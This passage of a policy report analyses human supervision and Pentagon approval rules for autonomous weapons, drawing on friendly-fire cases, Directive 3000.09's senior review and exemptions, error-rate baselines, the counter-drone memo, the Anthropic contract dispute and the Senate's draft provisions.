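Another case followed on 4 December, when the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter is believed to have hit it. This assessment is preliminary, so it is too early to draw lessons about supervision from it.

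### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing the state of the system has the best support. The Department of Defense requires interfaces for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A lack of such information contributed to the F/A-18 shootdowns of 2003 and 2024.

A warning light would not have been enough aboard Gettysburg, though. Earlier watches had repeatedly reset the IFF, and with eleven faults a day the crew would soon have stopped noticing the light. When the display shows a fault, what the crew may do needs to change as well. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, similarly concluded from an earlier shootdown that the order controlling when a unit may fire should depend partly on how much of the air picture the unit can see. The handover between watches is another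 point where a simple measure could help, such as requiring the incoming officer to sign a written list of faults.

**Disagreement prompts** show the operator evidence against the machine's label or the operator's own choice. Such a prompt might have shown Gettysburg's crew that the "missile" was flying at 300 knots along the route to the carrier. It could plausibly have helped, but the accident doesn't show that the crew would have heeded it, and the software could have used only data that reached the ship.

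False prompts are also a problem, because crews may learn to dismiss prompts that are usually wrong. Suppose a crew faces 20 missiles for every friendly aircraft, and a prompt appears for 80 percent of the aircraft and 10 percent of the missiles. For every 10 aircraft and 200 missiles, there will be 8 correct prompts and 20 false ones, so only 29 percent of prompts will be right. Operators could instead give their own judgement before seeing the machine's label, which makes the two less dependent on each other, but a crew with six seconds does not have time for this.

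**Drills with false tracks** give crews practice at spotting errors. If instructors make one track in ten false instead of one in 1,000, a crew that handles 200 tracks a year will see 20 errors a year. There is limited evidence that this works in combat. The Army retrained Patriot crews after 2003, but similar incidents still occurred in operational tests. TWZ reports that the Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg accident, but this count does not measure their results.

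Drills can also make crews too cautious, since a crew that has learned to expect one false track in ten may hesitate over a real missile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* reproduces an Army list of the harmful effects of friendly fire, which includes hesitation, loss of initiative and excessive supervision of units. Exercises should therefore contain enough real threats that a crew cannot score well by refusing to fire, and instructors should count both firing on false tracks and failing to fire on real threats as errors.

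**Lowering the workload** would probably have helped Gettysburg's crew, who were dealing with hours of attacks, a change of plan, a change of watch and a helicopter landing. But so many things went wrong at once that the investigation cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Too little work can also be harmful, because a person who watches an empty screen for hours becomes less vigilant. Removing distractions at moments of risk, such as when aircraft are returning to the carrier, seems more useful than reducing work in general. That takes people, but a Navy official told Breaking Defense that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

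### Does a person reduce errors overall?

Supporters of human control can cite several wrong attacks that people prevented. An F-15E crew steered its bomb away from a church in 1999, and Petrov dismissed a false missile warning in 1983. The crew knew what churches look like, and Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, information that was not built into their equipment. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

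Sceptics of human supervision can point to Iran Air Flight 655, Gettysburg and probably Kuwait, where people misidentified the target. People can misidentify aircraft even at close range. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft monitoring the area also failed to identify the helicopters correctly.

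These lists cannot show how much human supervision helps, because nobody knows how many wrong shots people have prevented or what an automatic weapon would have done with the same information. Software using data from Gettysburg's broken IFF, for example, might also have fired.

Specifying what the person is allowed to do resolves much of the disagreement. A supervisor who can only refuse a shot cannot add to the weapon's wrong engagements, and will reduce them by catching even a few. In all the sceptics' cases, people could also order a shot. That power lets them add errors of their own, such as firing at an unlabelled jet, even if they sit at the same console as a supervisor who can only veto.

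A supervisor who only refuses shots can still do harm by stopping right ones. Let *m* be the share of the machine's proposed engagements that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the supervisor stops, and *g* the share of right engagements that the supervisor stops by mistake. If a wrong engagement does *K* times as much harm as a missed right one, the supervisor reduces total harm when:

***K* × *m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *g***

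Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 engagements and the supervisor catches half of its errors. The condition then limits how often the supervisor may stop a right engagement:

| Harm of a wrong engagement compared with a missed one | Most right engagements the supervisor may stop |
|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 5% |
| Equal | 0.5% |
| One-tenth as great | 0.05% |

The top row might describe a drone hunting lorries near a town, and the bottom row a warship under missile attack. A supervisor can quite easily be worth having for the drone. To be worth having on the warship, a supervisor would have to be right about real missiles 1,999 times in 2,000, perhaps with six seconds for each. The requirement becomes stricter as the machine improves, because a smaller *m* leaves fewer errors for the supervisor to catch.

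The formula leaves out how commanders respond to having a supervisor. If they approve a wider search area or a looser target description because a person is watching, the weapon will propose more wrong attacks than before, and the supervisor may not catch enough of them to offset the increase.

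## Approval rules and the risk they accept

The US military needs the approval of three senior officials before it develops certain autonomous weapons, and again before it fields them. Directive 3000.09 sets out what the officials must check, but sets no limit on how many wrong attacks are acceptable.

### Who decides, and when

The Department of Defense calls the procedure senior review. It works as follows:

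1. The service or agency that wants the weapon determines whether it needs a review. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff can advise.
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US officer.
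3. Engineers develop and test the weapon.
4. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary.
5. If the officials do not approve, the military may not go ahead.

Any one of the three can therefore stop a weapon. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw, all three would miss it only 12.5 percent of the time. But the same working group supports all of them, so a mistake in its analysis could mislead all three.

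For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. For others, it begins after a review of the preliminary design. Research before that point needs no approval. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, as saying that the directive does not cover science and technology work and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Engineers already have a preliminary design by the first review, so if a reviewer wants the weapon to choose targets differently, the change may be expensive.

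Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the military bought it. This includes prototypes that troops take into combat, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

### What the officials check

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
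| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits | No separate check |
| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is a system to monitor changes |
| Testing | Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed its performance and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
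| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

If the weapon contains AI, the officials also check it against the department's ethical principles at both stages.

The table shows a gap in the second review. Before fielding, testers must have assessed the weapon's performance in a way that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but nobody has to confirm that it attacks non-targets as rarely as its designers planned. Officials can still ask about this and refuse approval if the answer is bad, but a rule requiring them to compare the test results with the plan would be stronger.

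The check on human judgment is also hard to apply, because the directive requires "appropriate levels" of it without defining them. Just Security notes that the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and drones, but two sets of officials could both follow the directive and reach opposite decisions about the same weapon.

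### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- **Operator-supervised weapons that defend people's surroundings**, such as bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers.
- **Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations.
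- **Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, for example by jamming a drone's radio link.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. All four kinds still need testing and a legal review. The department also wants officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

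Patriot and Phalanx appear to fit the exemption for defending bases and ships. If the directive had existed when the Army developed Patriot, which shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003, the senior officials would probably not have reviewed it. A crewed aircraft counts as equipment, even though a missile that hits it can kill the crew.

There are good reasons to exempt defensive weapons. They fire at things that come towards them, their crews are usually close enough to switch them off, and a ship without them may be lost. These reasons are weaker for networked weapons, because the directive also exempts a weapon that protects a base from somewhere else. They also make a wrong shot less harmful or more excusable, but not less likely. A lighter review, limited to how the weapon distinguishes friendly aircraft from missiles, would address the fault that caused the best-documented accidents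 and need not take long.

Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles by itself would need a review before a commander could use it to attack trucks.

### When a modified weapon comes back

An approved weapon needs a new review if a change in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside what the officials approved. A weapon that becomes autonomous, such as a drone that can choose targets after a software update, counts as new unless it is exempt.

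The rule rightly includes the environment, because the same software can be far more dangerous in one place than in another. For the search munition described earlier, the chance of a false attack when no target is present could be 5 percent in an empty desert and 92 percent near a busy road, so approval for use in the desert should not cover use near the road.

It is harder to decide when a series of small changes adds up to a large one. If a developer updates the software 20 times and each update raises the rate of false attacks by 5 percent, no single update looks important, but the final rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰). The directive calls for comparing the modified weapon with the one that officials approved, not with the previous version, so a program office that follows it should catch this increase. However, the weapon needs a new review only if it differs "substantially"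 from the approved one, and the directive does not quantify that either.

### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver can cover both stages, but it doesn't remove the separate requirements for testing and legal review or the duty to obey the law of war.

A waiver makes sense when troops are dying because they lack a weapon. But the directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could stay in service for years. Under the White House's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, an agency can get an exception to keep a contract with an AI company that repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies, but the exception lasts at most a year and the agency must report it within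 30 days. The same two conditions would improve the waiver for weapons.

### What "acceptable" means

The directive defines minimizing the probability and consequences of failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This wording can be read in two ways, which can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a drone must find 75 percent of targets to be useful, and officials consider one wrong attack in 1,000 missions acceptable. With a strict recognition threshold, the drone meets the safety limit but finds only 60 percent of targets. A looser threshold raises that to 80 percent but leads to four wrong attacks in 1,000 missions. If the drone must meet both requirements, officials should reject it or send it back to its engineers. If "acceptable" means as safe as the mission allows, they can approve it with the looser threshold.

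The first reading is better because the review procedure expressly allows officials to refuse a weapon, which would make little sense if military usefulness justified any risk. But without a numerical limit, officials who want the drone can easily adopt the second reading unnoticed and decide that four wrong attacks in 1,000 missions are acceptable.

There are serious arguments against putting a single numerical limit in the directive. A wrong attack by a small drone is less harmful than one by a large missile, and the rate of wrong attacks depends on where the commander sends the weapon. Tests can't confirm very low rates. An enemy might also use a published limit to learn how cautious American weapons are.

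Officials could still set a limit for each weapon despite these arguments. The Pentagon's fuze standard already allows no more than one accidental explosion per million fuzes before launch. A limit on wrong attacks would have to state the environment, the traffic and the unit, such as attacks per mission, and it could stay secret. Officials should write the limit down before they see the test results, since a limit chosen afterwards can be set to match whatever the weapon achieved. The research under secretary is already responsible for overseeing such thresholds, so the department wouldn't need a new policy.

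### Acceptable compared with what?

Someone who sets a limit can start from a fixed rate, from how often people make the same mistake, or from the record of the weapon being replaced. In this invented example, a new drone makes ten wrong attacks in 10,000 missions:

| Baseline | Wrong attacks per 10,000 missions | Does the drone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 5 | No |
| People doing the same mission | 20 | Yes |
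| The missile it replaces | 12 | Yes |

A **fixed limit** is easy to understand and hard to adjust for a favoured weapon. But it leaves out how the weapon compares with the alternatives. Rejecting the drone in the table would leave the army with the missile, which makes more wrong attacks. If the missile made only two, a new weapon could meet the fixed limit and still make more wrong attacks than the missile.

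**Human performance** seems a fair standard because the main argument for autonomous weapons is often that people make mistakes too, but it is hard to decide which people to compare them with. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to decide and poor communications, while a well-rested crew with a full air picture would probably make fewer errors. The best comparison is with trained people who have the same information and time as the machine, but armed forces seldom know how many chances to err their crews had. Even if average error rates are equal, copies of a program are more likely than human crews to all err at once.

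**The weapon being replaced** is usually the most practical baseline, because the military has records of it and would otherwise keep using it. The comparison can mislead if the new weapon is so cheap or convenient that commanders use it more. If the old missile flew 1,000 missions a year, it made 1.2 wrong attacks on average. If the drone flies 5,000 a year, it makes five on average. The drone is safer per mission, but people on the ground face about four times as many wrong attacks.

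Some weapons can do things no earlier weapon could, so they don't replace an existing one. The alternative might then be to send soldiers, use artillery or not attack at all, and each of these carries its own risks to bystanders.

The best starting point for an approval rule is a comparison with the weapon being replaced, as long as officials compare yearly totals of unintended engagements as well as rates per mission. They also need a separate limit on how bad a single day can be, because an average doesn't set one.

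### The cost of not firing

A weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks, but people may die because it did not fire. This trade-off gives a simple rule for a single unidentified object. Let *p* be the probability that the object is an enemy missile, *L* the number of lives that firing would save if it is one, and *W* the number of people that firing would kill if it is a friendly or civilian aircraft.

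1. Firing costs (1 − *p*) × *W* lives on average.
2. Holding fire costs *p* × *L* lives on average.
3. Firing is better if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which means ***p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)**.

Suppose firing at a real missile would save 30 sailors. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet carrying two people, firing saves more lives on average once the chance of a missile exceeds 2/32, or about 6 percent. If it could instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance has to exceed 290/320, or about 91 percent. A threshold that suits a warship far from civilian traffic could therefore lead to an airliner being shot down if the ship used it beneath an air route.

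The rule treats all lives as equal and assumes that the crew knows *p*, which the crew of USS Gettysburg badly misjudged because the ship's IFF was broken. The law of war and the rules of engagement may also forbid a shot that this calculation favours. But the calculation helps explain why no single error rate is acceptable for every weapon.

### When delay counts as a risk

Waiting to field a weapon carries a similar risk. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems, after a surge in unauthorized drone flights over US bases. Officials must treat delays in handling requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected version dated 5 November, they must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth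 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). They report these cases to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

ExecutiveGov describes several ways in which the memorandum shortens the process:

- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.
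- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues.
- Officials must use another service's or agency's existing approvals and test results when the threat is the same.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force.

The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these systems. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, adds that the memorandum doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

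Counting the harm from delay is sound in principle. Suppose that waiting 30 days for more tests exposes a base to a 2 percent chance of an attack that the weapon would have stopped and that would kill ten people. Waiting then loses an expected 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 lives. The tests have a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft. If the base is beside an airport and the aircraft carries 100 people, testing saves an expected 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 lives, so it's better to wait. At a remote base where the only aircraft carry two people, testing saves 0.01 lives, which is less than the 0.2 lost by waiting.

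According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is right, since the decision requires an estimate of both. But the paperwork gives officials an incentive to approve. An official who says no has to sign an explanation that goes to a task force whose job is to speed things up, and neither the announcement nor the press reports mention a similar record for an official who says yes. Requiring a written estimate of the risk to friendly and civilian aircraft with every approval would balance the incentives.

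Sharing approvals saves time but can cause a common-cause failure. If one service overlooks a flaw and others rely on its review, the same mistake reaches every base. An approval from a desert range also provides little evidence of safety at a base near a busy airport, so the safety of sharing approvals depends heavily on how officials interpret "the same use".

These faster reviews matter more because many automatic counter-drone weapons probably don't need senior review. An operator-supervised gun that protects a base from incoming drones fits the exemption for defensive weapons, so the main checks before it goes into service are the ordinary safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up.

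### The overdue update

The White House memorandum gives few details about the update to Directive 3000.09, which is due by 3 September. The update must account for advances in AI, ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's general policies, one of which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The memorandum defines all four terms. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under varied conditions, including some the designers did not intend. The distinction is useful for target recognition because the network in Shaya's experiments was reliable on familiar ground but not robust when the background changed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability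 to monitor a system and correct it. None of the definitions includes a required level, so if the new directive only copied them, "acceptable" would be no better defined than before.

No updated text was public by early December, but officials could have met the deadline by issuing an update without publishing it. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its memorandum. It gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could affect weapons more than a change of definitions would.

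Just Security argues for a limited update that would clarify "specific target group" and settle how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. CSIS proposes the larger change of counting targeting software as a weapon system. The narrower proposal would be easier to apply, but it could leave out software that chooses targets for weapons that a person then fires. For example, senior officials might review a drone but not the program that fills in its target list.

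### The dispute with Anthropic

A February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised the question of whether a supplier may set limits of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. By its account, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies, and a legal battle followed.

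A contractual ban excludes a use however well the model performs, while officials conducting a senior review can allow it if they find the risk acceptable. One argument for a ban is that a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than any customer and can refuse before a weapon exists. But a company answers to its owners, whereas the officials who approve weapons answer to an elected government and can see classified evidence about the threat. Even if the government makes the final decision, it would be unwise to approve a weapon against its supplier's technical advice without testing the point in dispute.

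Many observers see parts of the June memorandum as a response to the dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Unless agencies grant an exception, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

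The rule against outside control should prevent some failures. If a supplier could switch off a ship's defences during an attack, so could an enemy who broke into the supplier's network, and the crew might die. A bad update sent to every weapon at once would also be a common-cause failure. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't correct it until the government agrees. If the fault causes one wrong attack a day across a fleet and approval takes ten days, the delay allows ten more wrong attacks. The government therefore needs its own means of stopping the fleet, and someone on duty who can act on a supplier's warning the same day.

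### What the Senate committee proposed

The secretary of defense can change a directive, but only Congress can change a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the review into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to have:

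- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control; and
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. They would also prohibit using these technologies in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

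The most useful addition may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Serious accidents are too rare to give much warning. If a fleet made one wrong attack every five years and had 20 near misses for each one, it would record about four near misses a year, and a rise in that number could reveal a problem long before anyone died. The records could also provide the missing figures for older weapons and human crews, which officials need before they can use either as a baseline. The repository depends on people reporting their own mistakes, which Sagan found organizations often discourage.

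The committee would require the Pentagon's operational test office by law to ensure that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A cut that large could leave too few testers to meet the requirement.

The House and the Senate must agree on a final text before the committee's draft can become law. The draft also proposes a military command for robots and autonomous systems. As of October, only the Senate's version contained that provision, according to the National Law Review, which said it was unclear whether the final bill would include it. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Congress to go further and put the updated weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. That would make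 the rules harder to weaken, but slower to correct if a definition turned out to be wrong.

### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September, without waiting for Congress, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need new legislation.

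Until then, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems will try a new way of buying weapons that connects troops directly with developers and emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. The military will decide which systems to expand or abandon based on competitions, exercises and combat use, according to a Pentagon statement in Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026).

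Closer contact with troops could make weapons safer by involving operators earlier, which Ding found military software projects often fail to do. But if the military selects weapons by their results, it may favor those that do well on what is easy to count. A unit may know how many enemy vehicles its drones destroyed but not how many civilian ones. Unless someone investigates mistaken attacks as carefully as successful ones, the military may expand its use of the weapon with the loosest recognition threshold.

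The Senate committee's version of the command would have its own authority over operational testing, so the same organization would promote autonomous weapons and judge whether they work. The senior officials who approve weapons would still be outside the command, but they would depend on its test results. Keeping an independent office in charge of the final tests would be safer, even if it takes longer.

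Buying a weapon the new way doesn't exempt it from senior review, because the directive applies to any weapon that enters operational use. A combat trial of a drone that chooses its own targets would therefore need approval, even if a commander called it an experiment, unless the drone is exempt or the deputy secretary waives the review.

### Talks at the United Nations

American approval rules don't bind other countries, and governments have not agreed on common ones. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates land mines, decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that a group of government experts, set up in 2016, was still discussing a draft text in 2025. A United Nations policy paper, the *New Agenda for Peace*, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. By July 2026 its main goals remained unmet, partly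 because governments disagreed about what the term covers.

The disagreement over definitions affects what a ban would cover. If "fully autonomous" means any weapon that can choose and attack a target by itself, a ban would cover Phalanx, which many navies would refuse to give up. If it means only weapons that nobody supervises, a government could comply by assigning one operator to watch 100 drones. Supporters of a treaty, such as Human Rights Watch, would avoid this choice by prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The regulations would need to state limits that inspectors or courts could apply.

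The convention's mine protocol is a precedent for such limits, because its rules on self-destruction and self-deactivation set acceptable failure rates for a weapon that acts without an operator. But engineers can test a mine's timer and battery before use, whereas the rate at which a drone attacks the wrong vehicles depends on the traffic, the terrain and the enemy. A treaty could more easily limit things that don't vary like this, such as how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and how many attacks it may make before a person has to approve more.
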